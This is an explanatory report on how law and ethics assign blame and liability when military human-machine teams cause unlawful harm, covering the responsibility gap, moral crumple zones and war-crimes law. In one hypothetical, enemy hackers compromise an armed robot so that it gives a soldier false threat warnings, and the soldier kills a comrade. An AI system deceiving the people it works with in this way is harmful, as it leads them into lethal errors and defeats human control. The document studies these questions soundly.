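# Regulating military human-machine teams so that people remain blameworthy and liable

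## What is a military human-machine team, and what do blameworthiness and liability mean?

A military human-machine team is one or more people and one or more artificial agents working towards a shared goal, each informing and influencing the other. An artificial agent here means software or a robot that perceives, recommends or acts with some independence from moment-to-moment human instruction. A pilot who flies with uncrewed aircraft belongs to such a team, and so may a staff officer who plans operations with software. Armed forces want these teams partly because sensors now collect more data than people can absorb in time, and because machines can take over dangerous or repetitive work.

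Sometimes a team of this kind will cause unlawful harm, for example by killing civilians. Courts have traditionally looked for a person who did wrong and held that person responsible. This is harder when the person acted on facts supplied by a machine, and the person's earlier instructions shaped what the machine supplied. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) argues that liability will depend on the details of that interaction. It proposes adapting a scheme from Australian road freight law, the "chain of responsibility", which puts a safety duty on everyone who influences a hazardous activity. Any such proposal depends on which arrangements count as a team and what blame and liability mean.

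### Competing definitions of the team

No definition of a military human-machine team is generally accepted. In *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note on the design of future forces, the UK Ministry of Defence attributed military advantage to "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into warfighting systems". This phrase describes a military aim and covers almost any successful combination of soldier and machine, without specifying which informs or directs the other. The ministry still uses the note, which it listed among the underpinning documents of *Developing Command and Control* (2025).

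Walker-Munro and Assaad attribute to the Australian Army a definition under which autonomous or robotic systems join military teams "to achieve tactical outputs that neither machines nor people could deliver independently". The paper they cite, *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), is an occasional paper with a notice that its views are not necessarily official policy. The Australian Department of Defence's later official policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), does not define human-machine teaming. It lists teaming as an example of a "control model", meaning an arrangement for how a user and an AI system interact and how people keep control. Direct human oversight and supervision is a separate example, as is teaming between machines. The policy makes a designated official responsible for applying the appropriate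 model to each system, but gives the official no test for telling supervision from teaming.

Academics have at least tried to supply a test for what counts as a human-machine team. Walker-Munro and Assaad tried several definitions against ordinary cases. One requires goals that neither human nor machine could reach alone, but it fails for a car, which either can drive. Another requires a structure that uses each side's strengths and works around its limits to pursue shared goals. An armed drone and its distant operator seem to satisfy this, although their relationship looks more like supervision. Walker-Munro and Assaad settled on a "bi-directional combination of human and machine capabilities" working towards an aligned goal. The most important part of this definition is "bi-directional", which means that each side influences the other. The machine displays sensor data or predicted weapon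 effects that influence what the person does, and the person's commands to select or track a target influence what the machine does next.

Research on "human-AI teams" covers very different kinds of team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist*, analysed 53 papers reporting experiments and sorted the teams into five types: AI assistant, ad-hoc dependency, ad-hoc forced dependency, paired equanimity and group equanimity. In one experiment, a person and a facial recognition system decided who could enter a building; in another, two people and an AI carried out aerial reconnaissance. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer safely between such different teams, which is a reason for care when citing "human-AI teaming" experiments in support of a military rule.

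They also borrow a scale of interdependence from psychology. For legal purposes, it is more useful than the names of the types. In *pooled* work, members contribute separately. In *sequential* work, one must act before another can. *Reciprocal* work goes back and forth between two members, and in *intensive* work all of them interact as a unit. If software proposes a target once and an officer accepts or rejects it, the work would be sequential. If a pilot redirects a drone, looks at what it finds and redirects it again, the work is reciprocal, and an investigator would have far more exchanges to reconstruct.

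The machine in a human-machine team can be software without a physical body. In *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023), the Atlantic Council urged the US Department of Defense to extend its definitions to agents without physical form, such as decision-support software. Bode and Nadibaidze, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, apply the term to both uncrewed platforms and software. A definition limited to robots would leave out much of the influence machines have on decisions to use force.

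### Why the definition matters in law

A poorly written definition can make a law regulate the wrong things. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of Nevada, whose legislators first defined autonomous vehicles as those that substitute artificial intelligence for human decision-making. That definition covered ordinary cars with crash avoidance systems and anti-lock brakes, and the legislature soon repealed the law.

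The important distinction in military teams is between using a tool, supervising a machine and working with a partner. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Towards Game Theoretic Human Machine Teaming* uses artillery as its example of a tool, because a gun cannot independently collect, process and act on information. If a shell hits a hospital, investigators can examine the observer's report, the commander's order, the crew's aim and the condition of the gun. Supervision adds a duty to watch the machine and step in. Failing to step in can be the supervisor's fault only if the supervisor has some independent view of what the machine is doing. A machine partner that selects and interprets the information may leave the person without that independent view. Investigators then have to ask how the machine's output formed the person's belief and whether it was reasonable to rely on that output.

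The boundary is blurred. A drone operator who is nominally a supervisor may still see the battlefield only through the drone's sensors. The label in a policy document should therefore not settle who is liable, because the actual flow of information between person and machine is better evidence.

### Three present examples

The most visible example is a crewed aircraft accompanied by uncrewed "wingmen". Boeing Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built for this role, first flew in 2021, and the US Air Force plans to spend more than $8.9 billion on its equivalent programme between fiscal years 2025 and 2029. The pilot becomes more like a mission commander, who must divide limited attention among several aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence reports trials from 2016 in which operators could manage up to four or five systems at once, provided none required concentrated attention. When one task became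 more demanding, operators paid markedly less attention to the others. Walker-Munro and Assaad imagine a possible consequence, in which a pilot attacks a convoy that sensor drones have assessed as a legitimate target, but the vehicles are carrying refugees.

In a targeting cell, the artificial agent may be a decision-support system, which is software that gives a person analysis or recommendations to decide on. Walker-Munro and Assaad cite Athena AI, a product that distinguishes legitimate targets from objects that the law of war protects. The Cove, a professional discussion site of the Australian Army, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from a model supplied by a partner country or organisation. The commander neither produced nor reviewed the recommendation, cannot fully audit it, and has ninety seconds to decide. A person in this position formally makes the decision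 but may do very little of the reasoning behind it.

A software agent in a headquarters works further from the weapon. It might sort incoming reports, summarise them or compare courses of action. The UK Government, in *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* (2024), expects operational commanders to rely on human-machine teaming to analyse large data sets, and concedes that it is "unclear" who takes responsibility for a model's errors. The Australian Department of Defence says it is still investigating AI support for commanders. A mistaken summary may pass through several human decisions before anybody is hurt, which makes its contribution to the harm easy to overlook.

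### Blameworthiness and the forms of legal responsibility

Blameworthiness is moral. A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame because of what they knew and freely chose when they could have done otherwise. Liability is legal, and means being answerable to a court or to another state. The two often coincide, and Walker-Munro and Assaad treat blameworthiness as the common foundation of criminal and civil law. But an employer may be liable for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, and a blameworthy person may escape conviction for lack of evidence.

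| | Purpose | Who pursues it | Standard of proof | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness | Judging what a person deserves for a choice | Anyone with grounds to judge | None fixed by law | Censure; a moral basis for punishment |
| Criminal liability | Punishment, deterrence and protection of the public | Almost always the state | Beyond reasonable doubt | Imprisonment, a fine, a criminal record |
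| Civil liability | Repair of a breach of rights | Usually the injured party | Balance of probabilities (more likely than not) | Compensation or a court order |
| A state's international responsibility | Compliance with obligations owed to other states | Usually an injured state | No single standard; the International Court of Justice requires fully conclusive evidence for the gravest charges | An end to the breach, and reparation such as restitution, compensation or an apology |

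The difference between crimes and civil wrongs matters particularly for teams. Walker-Munro and Assaad quote a 1988 English case, *CBS Songs v Amstrad*, in which the House of Lords considered three people who break into a house at the urging of a fourth. In criminal law, each of the four commits an offence and is punished separately, and the court has to examine each person's own guilt. In civil law, the three who did the damage are jointly and severally liable, as is the inciter if he procured the wrong. The owner can recover the whole loss from any of them, and the court can leave the defendants to argue over their shares afterwards.

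Walker-Munro and Assaad also draw on the legal scholar Robert Cooter's idea that criminal law imposes sanctions whereas civil law puts a price on an activity. This suggests a weakness in relying on compensation alone, because a defence ministry with a large budget could pay for the refugees' deaths and carry on as before. Civil courts can sometimes also award exemplary damages, which punish deliberate and sufficiently reprehensible conduct.

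A state is itself responsible for its breaches of international law. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to an armed conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. Another state can generally establish a breach without identifying a guilty individual, unless the obligation depends on a state of mind, as the prohibition of genocide does. No one goes to prison when a state is found in breach, and victims' families ordinarily cannot bring their own claim before the International Court of Justice.

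### The guilty mind and the three conditions of blame

Most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind, in addition to the prohibited act. Intent covers meaning to do the act and meaning to bring about its result. Knowledge is awareness that the result will follow. A reckless person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person fails to take the care a reasonable person would take. Negligence is often enough for civil liability, but it is enough for only some crimes. Legislatures also create strict liability offences, which require no proof of a mental state, though Walker-Munro and Assaad note that these are usually minor or regulatory.

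A good motive does not by itself excuse an unlawful act. In *Respublica v Caldwell*, a Pennsylvania case of 1785, the court rejected the defence of a man who had built a wharf on public property and argued that the local community wanted it and benefited from it. Similarly, a pilot's sincere wish to protect friendly troops would not by itself excuse an unlawful attack.

The convoy shows how a machine's error affects these categories. The pilot intended to hit the vehicles but believed they were military, and so did not intend to kill refugees. If the pilot knew that the drones often confused civilian and military vehicles, the pilot was arguably reckless. If the pilot did not know this but a careful pilot would have checked, the pilot was negligent, and a serious criminal charge may fail although a civil claim could succeed. The criminal case against a person who relied on a machine's mistake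 is weaker when the mistake was more convincing.

Walker-Munro and Assaad use three conditions for blame, which they take from the philosopher Andreas Matthias and from Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini. To be blameworthy, a person must have known the relevant facts, had a suitable alternative and been free to choose it.

A person may lack *knowledge* when their machine partner malfunctions and gives them nonsensical feedback. But they may still deserve blame for being ignorant if they had the time and means to check and did not.

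Whether a person had *suitable alternatives* depends partly on what they thought possible and partly on the wider social context. A machine can reduce those alternatives without giving any false information. The UK Ministry of Defence warned against filtering that leaves an operator with only one rational option, producing "the illusion of a human made decision". A lack of good options does not necessarily remove legal liability, since choosing the lesser of two evils can still infringe somebody's rights.

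*Freedom to choose* varies with the setting. Walker-Munro and Assaad expect much less of it in a combat zone than in an administrative office, and perhaps none in an extreme emergency or where human and machine are inextricably combined. They would weigh all three conditions to decide how responsible a person is, adjusting for the machine's effect on that person's decision. This describes moral judgement sensibly, but they give no way to measure the adjustment, and a criminal court must still either convict or acquit.

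### Who might have to answer

Walker-Munro and Assaad sometimes write of the liability of the team. A team is not a legal person, so a court has to find a human being or an organisation to punish or order to pay. In the convoy case, the operator is the pilot who fired. The commander may have ordered the mission, or sent the drones out despite known defects. An official accepted the system's risks on behalf of the armed force. Australian policy calls this person the Accountable Officer, and the Australian Department of Defence gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples. A programmer may have written the software that misread the vehicles. Bode and Nadibaidze point out that the workers who labelled the training data also shaped what the machine does, although their part is no longer visible when a soldier uses it. The maker is the company that sold the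 drones, and the state deployed them.

Neither Britain nor Australia includes the machine on this list. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that no present or foreseeable machine has ethical or legal autonomy. In *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), it bases human responsibility on meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires enough human involvement to keep people in control of force. The Australian Department of Defence states that accountability "cannot be transferred to a technology". Several people and organisations may therefore answer for the same deaths, each on a different legal basis. They may also all have reasonable excuses, which philosophers and lawyers call a responsibility gap.

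## How does two-way influence make it harder to say who is responsible?

In the refugee convoy case, both the pilot and the engineers who built the drones may have an excuse. The pilot fired because the drones had assessed the vehicles as legitimate targets. The engineers might answer that the pilot sent the drones somewhere nobody had tested them. An investigator cannot judge the pilot without knowing what the drones displayed, and may not be able to explain the display without knowing what the pilot had asked the drones to do.

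### Three cases

Walker-Munro and Assaad based three hypothetical cases on existing technology. In the convoy case, which draws on the Royal Australian Air Force's Loyal Wingman project, the drones misinterpreted their sensor data, and nobody acted maliciously. They add that the pilot might have averted the disaster by looking at the target, as some earlier air forces required. Britain's "Dambusters" crews in the Second World War, for example, could not drop their bombs until they had the dam in sight.

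In the second case, a destroyer's radar detects an approaching aircraft, and the ship's automated defences assess its behaviour as benign, but the captain believes it is preparing to attack and opens fire. The aircraft turns out to be an allied fighter from a neighbouring battlegroup. Walker-Munro and Assaad adapted this case from an incident in 1996, when a Japanese destroyer shot down a US Intruder aircraft.

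In the third case, a platoon patrols a foreign country with an armed robot teamed with one of the soldiers. The platoon does not know that enemy forces have hacked the robot's software. The robot suddenly presents false threat warnings, and the soldier opens fire and kills a member of the platoon.

Walker-Munro and Assaad see two-way communication as the central obstacle to assigning responsibility in all three cases. The destroyer case fits this claim less well than the other two, because the captain rejected a correct assessment and could have held fire. Unless the system had a history of missing real attacks, the captain looks much like any officer who ignores a good report. The case is more useful when compared with the convoy case, where the pilot erred by trusting a machine, whereas the captain erred by distrusting one. A rule that blamed whoever turned out to be mistaken would not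 help either of them decide when to rely on the machine.

### How the machine affects the person

The machine filters the facts before a person sees them. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes research on cockpit displays in which software interprets radar and other sensor data and shows the pilot moving icons. Each icon indicates what an object probably is, how much of a threat it poses and where it is likely to go. In the convoy case, an icon for a military vehicle would leave out the luggage tied to the roof. This weakens the knowledge condition of blame, since the pilot cannot see what is missing. But a pilot who knows that such displays leave things out may still have a duty to check.

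Software can start filtering information long before anyone considers an attack. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* tells a fictional story about technology that advanced militaries already use. Algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month as potential targets, including one where unmarked trucks have been coming and going. Even if an officer later chooses carefully among the twelve, software has already determined which sites the officer considers.

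The machine may also rank the options, which affects whether the condition of suitable alternatives is met. If a display lists three targets in order of priority, waiting and turning back may not appear on it. Walker-Munro and Assaad ask whether the machine has already made the decision if only one option looks reasonable. Seeing only one reasonable option should not be a general excuse, because the pilot can still decline to fire. A ranked list removes an alternative only if the pilot has no realistic chance of noticing or taking it.

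Finally, the machine can set the pace of decisions, which leaves people less free to choose. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that operators of some air defence systems may have only seconds to authorise force, which makes critical deliberation impossible. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Speed also makes ignorance easier to excuse, because it is unfair to blame people for skipping a check they had no time to make. But somebody usually chose the speed, and if a commander gave the pilot ten seconds when ten minutes were available, the pilot's lack of time is evidence against the commander.

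### How the person affects the machine

People begin to influence the machine before the mission, when somebody decides how strong the evidence must be before the drones report a vehicle as military. With a low threshold, the drones detect more enemy vehicles but also misreport more buses as military. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the same trade-off in a system for diagnosing lung cancer, whose designers made missed cancers highly improbable and took much less precaution against false alarms. If an officer chose a low threshold, that choice partly caused the mistake about the convoy, even though the pilot received the false report from the machine.

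During the flight, the pilot directs the search and can correct or override what the drones report. If the pilot becomes suspicious of one group of vehicles and sends the drones back for another look, they collect more data on that group and less on everything else. The pilot may then take the new report as independent confirmation, even though the pilot's own suspicion helped to produce it. If the software learns during use, the pilot's approval of a classification may also make similar classifications more likely in future. This weakens the case against the manufacturer, which could not know what the pilot would later ask for or approve.

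Repeated exchanges with a machine change the person too. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the result "habituated compliance". They argue that commanders develop judgement by exercising it independently, so repeatedly deferring to software erodes their ability to recognise a bad recommendation. A pilot who has approved hundreds of correct assessments may approve the next one with hardly any conscious thought. If that is a fault, it developed over months, and the air force that trained the pilot contributed to it.

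An enemy who corrupts the channel can exploit several of these effects at once. The false warnings deprived the soldier of knowledge and created an apparent emergency that left little time to question them. The hackers are to blame for the deception, but the soldier's own side may never identify them. Investigators would still need to ask whether someone left the software poorly protected or failed to teach the soldiers that a warning could be false.

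### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias argued that learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. The argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires the three conditions of blame: knowledge, suitable alternatives and freedom to choose.
2. With an ordinary machine, control normally lies with the operator if the machine works as specified, and with the manufacturer if it does not.
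3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it operates, so that neither manufacturer nor operator can sufficiently predict or control what it does.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The example for the third premise is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had since changed its own parameters. A person can't always supervise such a machine either, because it may have better information than its supervisor or work too fast to follow.

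The third premise is the most doubtful, because people can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict exactly how it will turn out. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well does not rule out errors. But if tests showed that the drones misread one civilian convoy in fifty, a commander who sent them over a refugee route without further checks would know enough to be reckless. The premise is also weaker if engineers locked the drones' software before the flight, since it would then apply mainly to errors that reasonable testing could not reveal. Such errors are possible because engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned and must infer it from the network's behaviour, as Matthias explains.

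Sparrow uses the gap to object to any use of autonomous weapons. Sparrow argues that in a just war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for deaths, especially those of civilians, and that fighting without meeting this requirement treats the enemy "like vermin". Sparrow then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and considers who should be put on trial.

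The programmers may have warned the buyers about the risk. Even if they did not, holding them responsible for an autonomous machine's choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire that may land off target. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that if no one can justly be held responsible, deploying the weapon is unethical.

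The convoy case is different because a person, the pilot, approved the attack. Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval would avoid the dilemma in the short to medium term. But part of the dilemma remains, because the pilot relied on the software's classification of the target, shown on the cockpit display, so perhaps no person decided that these vehicles were military.

### Replies to the argument

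*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that arguments like Sparrow's rely on an incoherent idea of the weapon. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers partly answers this objection. Children can make real choices in battle without understanding enough to deserve punishment, and their adult commanders do not fully control them. But the comparison also supports Sparrow's critics, since few people would excuse the adults who sent the children to fight.

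Other replies rely on military organisation. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem because it already distributes responsibility among its members. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Voluntary acceptance makes it less unfair to hold that person to account, but they still know no more about what happened over the convoy, so it supports liability better than blameworthiness.

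Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes treating people who work with opaque systems as "handlers", starting from an analogy with dog handlers. Handlers need to understand their partner's strengths and limits, and Wood argues that this role makes their responsibility for outcomes clear and traceable. The analogy explains well why some unpredictability does not excuse a handler. It is less convincing when a pilot has had no chance to learn how their drones fail.

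Filler gives the most forceful reply in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, arguing that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. Commanders exercise judgement when they define targets and limits, even if a machine later acts too fast for them to intervene. Filler considers trusting an algorithm without question ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. Filler also argues that if nobody can reliably understand a system in the setting where it will operate, using it is itself wrong, and those who authorised it are culpable.

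Filler's reply answers much of Sparrow's argument by pointing to human control earlier in time. The two also agree in part, since both would rule out the least predictable weapons. Filler's example of command responsibility is less persuasive. A US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship negligently collides with another can lose her command, but removing her takes less justification than blaming her for a death. Filler's reply works best when a commander could have foreseen the failure, and is weaker when careful people at every stage had no reason to expect it.

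### Distributed agency

Bode questions whether people and machines should be treated as separate candidates for responsibility, as they have been in the debate so far. She argues that their interaction produces "distributed agency", in which the capacity to decide and act arises from the relationship between them. US and UK military documents tend to assume a hierarchy in which people use AI as a tool, which Bode argues understates how much the interaction changes people's decisions.

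She places different practices on a spectrum from human to machine agency. A pilot who has time to study the drones' video and question their assessment can exercise more agency than one who has seconds to approve an icon. A real operation probably involves several such relationships at once. Other software may have suggested the road to search, and another officer may have accepted that suggestion before the pilot took off. A rule that covers only the pilot's final approval would miss these earlier exchanges.

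Having agency in this sense does not make a machine blameworthy. Bode stresses that international law depends on human accountability, and wants people to remain able to exercise their agency. The danger is that as agency shifts towards the machine, the people involved deserve less blame and nobody else deserves more. Bode offers the spectrum as a way for armed forces to map their practices and decide which are acceptable. It would be hard to use in court, because she gives no method for measuring where a practice falls on it.

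People may also feel responsible for things they did not control, which Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, calls "moral enmeshment". Alexander suggests that soldiers may experience an autonomous weapon's killings as their own, drawing on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who wrote of a chimpanzee and its stick acting together to reach a banana. The argument is theoretical, but investigators have reason to be cautious, because a pilot's sincere guilt about the refugees would not show that the pilot could have prevented their deaths.

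### The moral crumple zone

When agency is spread across a system, blame may still fall on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

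One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

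News reports focused on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The automated system received information that the operators did not. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks, had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and had directed workers to cut corners when testing the valves. Blaming the operators alone drew attention away from the people who had designed and managed the conditions in which they worked.

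The pilot could be in a similar position. Cockpit recordings would show the pilot approving the attack, while the choice of threshold and the decision to skip a test would be recorded in older files that are harder to access. Public reactions may make this worse. In experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned more responsibility to a human paired with AI than to one paired with another human.

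A moral crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap. If nobody fully deserves the blame for the refugees' deaths, convicting the pilot may satisfy the demand for a culprit and still be unfair. A rule that only guarantees that someone is held responsible could therefore produce the injustice Matthias feared.

### Is there a true gap, or only a problem of proof?

The answer depends partly on which kind of responsibility is missing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses teams of people and robot swarms, distinguishes four gaps. In a *culpability gap*, nobody can legitimately be blamed. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain why a decision was made. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens get no explanation from public institutions. In an *active responsibility gap*, nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm beforehand.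 These gaps can occur separately, so a court might convict the pilot while the air force never explains why the drones failed. According to the paper, having a human supervisor in name only does not close the gaps.

Many of the difficulties in the convoy case are problems of proof. Walker-Munro and Assaad point out that trade secrets and military secrecy may keep investigators from seeing the software, and that judges and jurors may not understand it even if they do see it. They also note that legal systems differ in how they treat impaired mental capacity, and ask whether working with a machine can count as an impairment. Filler is more optimistic, because automated systems can record the information they used and the options they rejected, often more objectively than people can. But Filler insists that tracing a decision is different from holding someone accountable for it.

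A complete record of every test, setting, display and command would often reveal someone at fault. It might show that the pilot ignored a warning, that a commander allowed no time for checks, or that engineers never tested how the drones responded to civilian convoys. In these versions of the case, the apparent gap in responsibility was only a lack of evidence.

Even a complete record could not show for certain what the pilot would have believed if the drones had displayed something else. Two-way influence makes this especially hard to determine, because a different display would also have changed the pilot's next command and what the drones reported after it. Criminal guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, so this uncertainty may lead to an acquittal just as surely as a true gap would.

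It is still possible that everyone took reasonable care and the refugees died anyway. That would be a true culpability gap, though such gaps are not unique to AI. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, and notes that society bears the cost of such accidents. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

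Military teams probably don't have to be like this. The first time drones misread a convoy, everyone may be surprised. But if the air force investigates and finds out why, whoever sends the same drones out again without better checks knows the risk and can be blamed for taking it.

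## Whom can existing law hold responsible?

After a first attack on a refugee convoy, the pilot can plead an honest mistake, and the commander can reply that nobody knew the drones made such errors. Courts would treat a second attack very differently, because by then somebody would have known. But the branches of law differ in how much a person must have known to be held responsible, and some protect armed forces even from claims of negligence.

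### The pilot and the crime of attacking civilians

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 30, the prosecutor must generally prove intent and knowledge, so proving that the pilot meant to fire is not enough. A person intends a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. According to *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023), the ICC's appeal judges have interpreted this awareness as virtual certainty.

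A pilot who thinks the vehicles are carrying troops intends to attack troops. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the mental element of the crime, even if the mistake is unreasonable. Judges may disbelieve a pilot whose story is absurd. But if the machine's display misled the pilot by labelling the vehicles as military, a recording of it would support the pilot's account better than most witnesses could.

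The number of deaths makes little difference to criminal liability because, as Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, the law almost always defines war crimes of this kind by conduct and not by result. A pilot who fires at a bus knowing it is full of civilians commits the crime even if the shot misses, while a pilot who kills forty refugees by mistake does not commit it.

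In September 2009, German Colonel Georg Klein called in US aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan. He relied on an informant and on infrared video that showed people near the tankers but not whether they were fighters or civilians. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed only insurgents were present. Software that labelled everyone in the video as hostile would have strengthened his defence.

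This defence is not available when the machine is right and the attacker knows that civilians will die. The Rome Statute also criminalises launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool had found his approximate location from his intercepted calls. Officers approved the strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. Any criminal case over such a strike would depend on how the officers weighed the harm they knew it would cause.

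### The dispute over recklessness

Lawyers disagree about whether a pilot who only suspected the truth could be guilty. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. In its commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. It describes recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this approach when it tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo.

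The ICC has been stricter. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the court's judges reaffirmed in the *Katanga* case that Article 30 excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, the civil-law concept of foreseeing a harmful outcome and accepting the risk.

Suppose the pilot had read a test report showing that the drones misidentified one civilian convoy in fifty. A two per cent error rate is far from virtual certainty, so the ICC would probably acquit. Judges following *Galić* would ask whether the pilot had accepted the risk that these particular people were civilians, and might convict on the same evidence.

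An Australian pilot would probably face an Australian court first, because the ICC acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Australia's Criminal Code has its own crime of attacking civilians, and the Code's general rules normally require only recklessness about the circumstances of an offence. An Australian court could therefore arguably convict a pilot who knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the vehicles were civilian, even if the ICC could not.

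In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), the legal scholar Marta Bo argues that a standard based on risk-taking would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians. But she concludes that even this standard would not support a conviction in most cases of human-machine teaming, because the machine affects how people think. A person has to notice a risk before accepting it, and a display that labels a target without showing any uncertainty can remove the doubt that would have made the pilot reckless. The dispute over recklessness therefore matters less for a pilot who trusts the system than for the people who saw its test results.

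A negligence standard would make a pilot liable for failing to look as carefully as they should have. Coco considers using this standard to close the gap, but notes that the higher threshold in international criminal law is deliberate. Spadaro objects that convicting operators who could neither understand nor stop a weapon would undermine the moral legitimacy of criminal law. This objection is weaker if the pilot could easily have flown closer to check.

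Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, doubts that machines create a special problem. Soldiers who honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank already escape punishment, so Heller argues that autonomous weapons matter only if they widen this gap. Bo replied in 2025 that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable. She also argues that the comparison makes little sense for teams, because human and machine errors cause each other and investigators cannot count them separately. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it does not make the pilot guilty under present law. When Bo wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting.

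### Can a commander answer for a machine's "crime"?

If the pilot escapes, prosecutors may turn to the commander. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, states must make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders criminally liable for certain failures to do so. Spadaro identifies three elements common to the different versions of command responsibility:

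1. The commander was the superior of the people who committed the crime and had effective control over them, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
2. The commander knew about the crimes, or met a lower standard of knowledge that varies between treaties.
3. The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them to the authorities.

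The Rome Statute also requires that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise control properly.

The differences in the second element could decide a case. The test in Additional Protocol I is whether superiors had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. The test in the Rome Statute is whether a military commander "should have known". A commander who left reports of unlawful attacks unread could be liable under either text, but one who never asked for reports has a better defence under the Protocol.

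All of this assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. In the convoy case the pilot may not have committed one, so some lawyers have proposed treating the machine as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers, since the commander can direct the weapon, restrict it to an area or withdraw it.

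Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, and missiles are not considered subordinates. The ICC's trial judges listed signs of effective control in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader. These included the power to promote and discipline members of the force, and whether the leader represented their shared ideology. Such signs make sense only for people. Command responsibility also includes a duty to repress crimes, but a commander can't punish a drone or send it for trial. In Spadaro's view, reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves the purposes of punishment.

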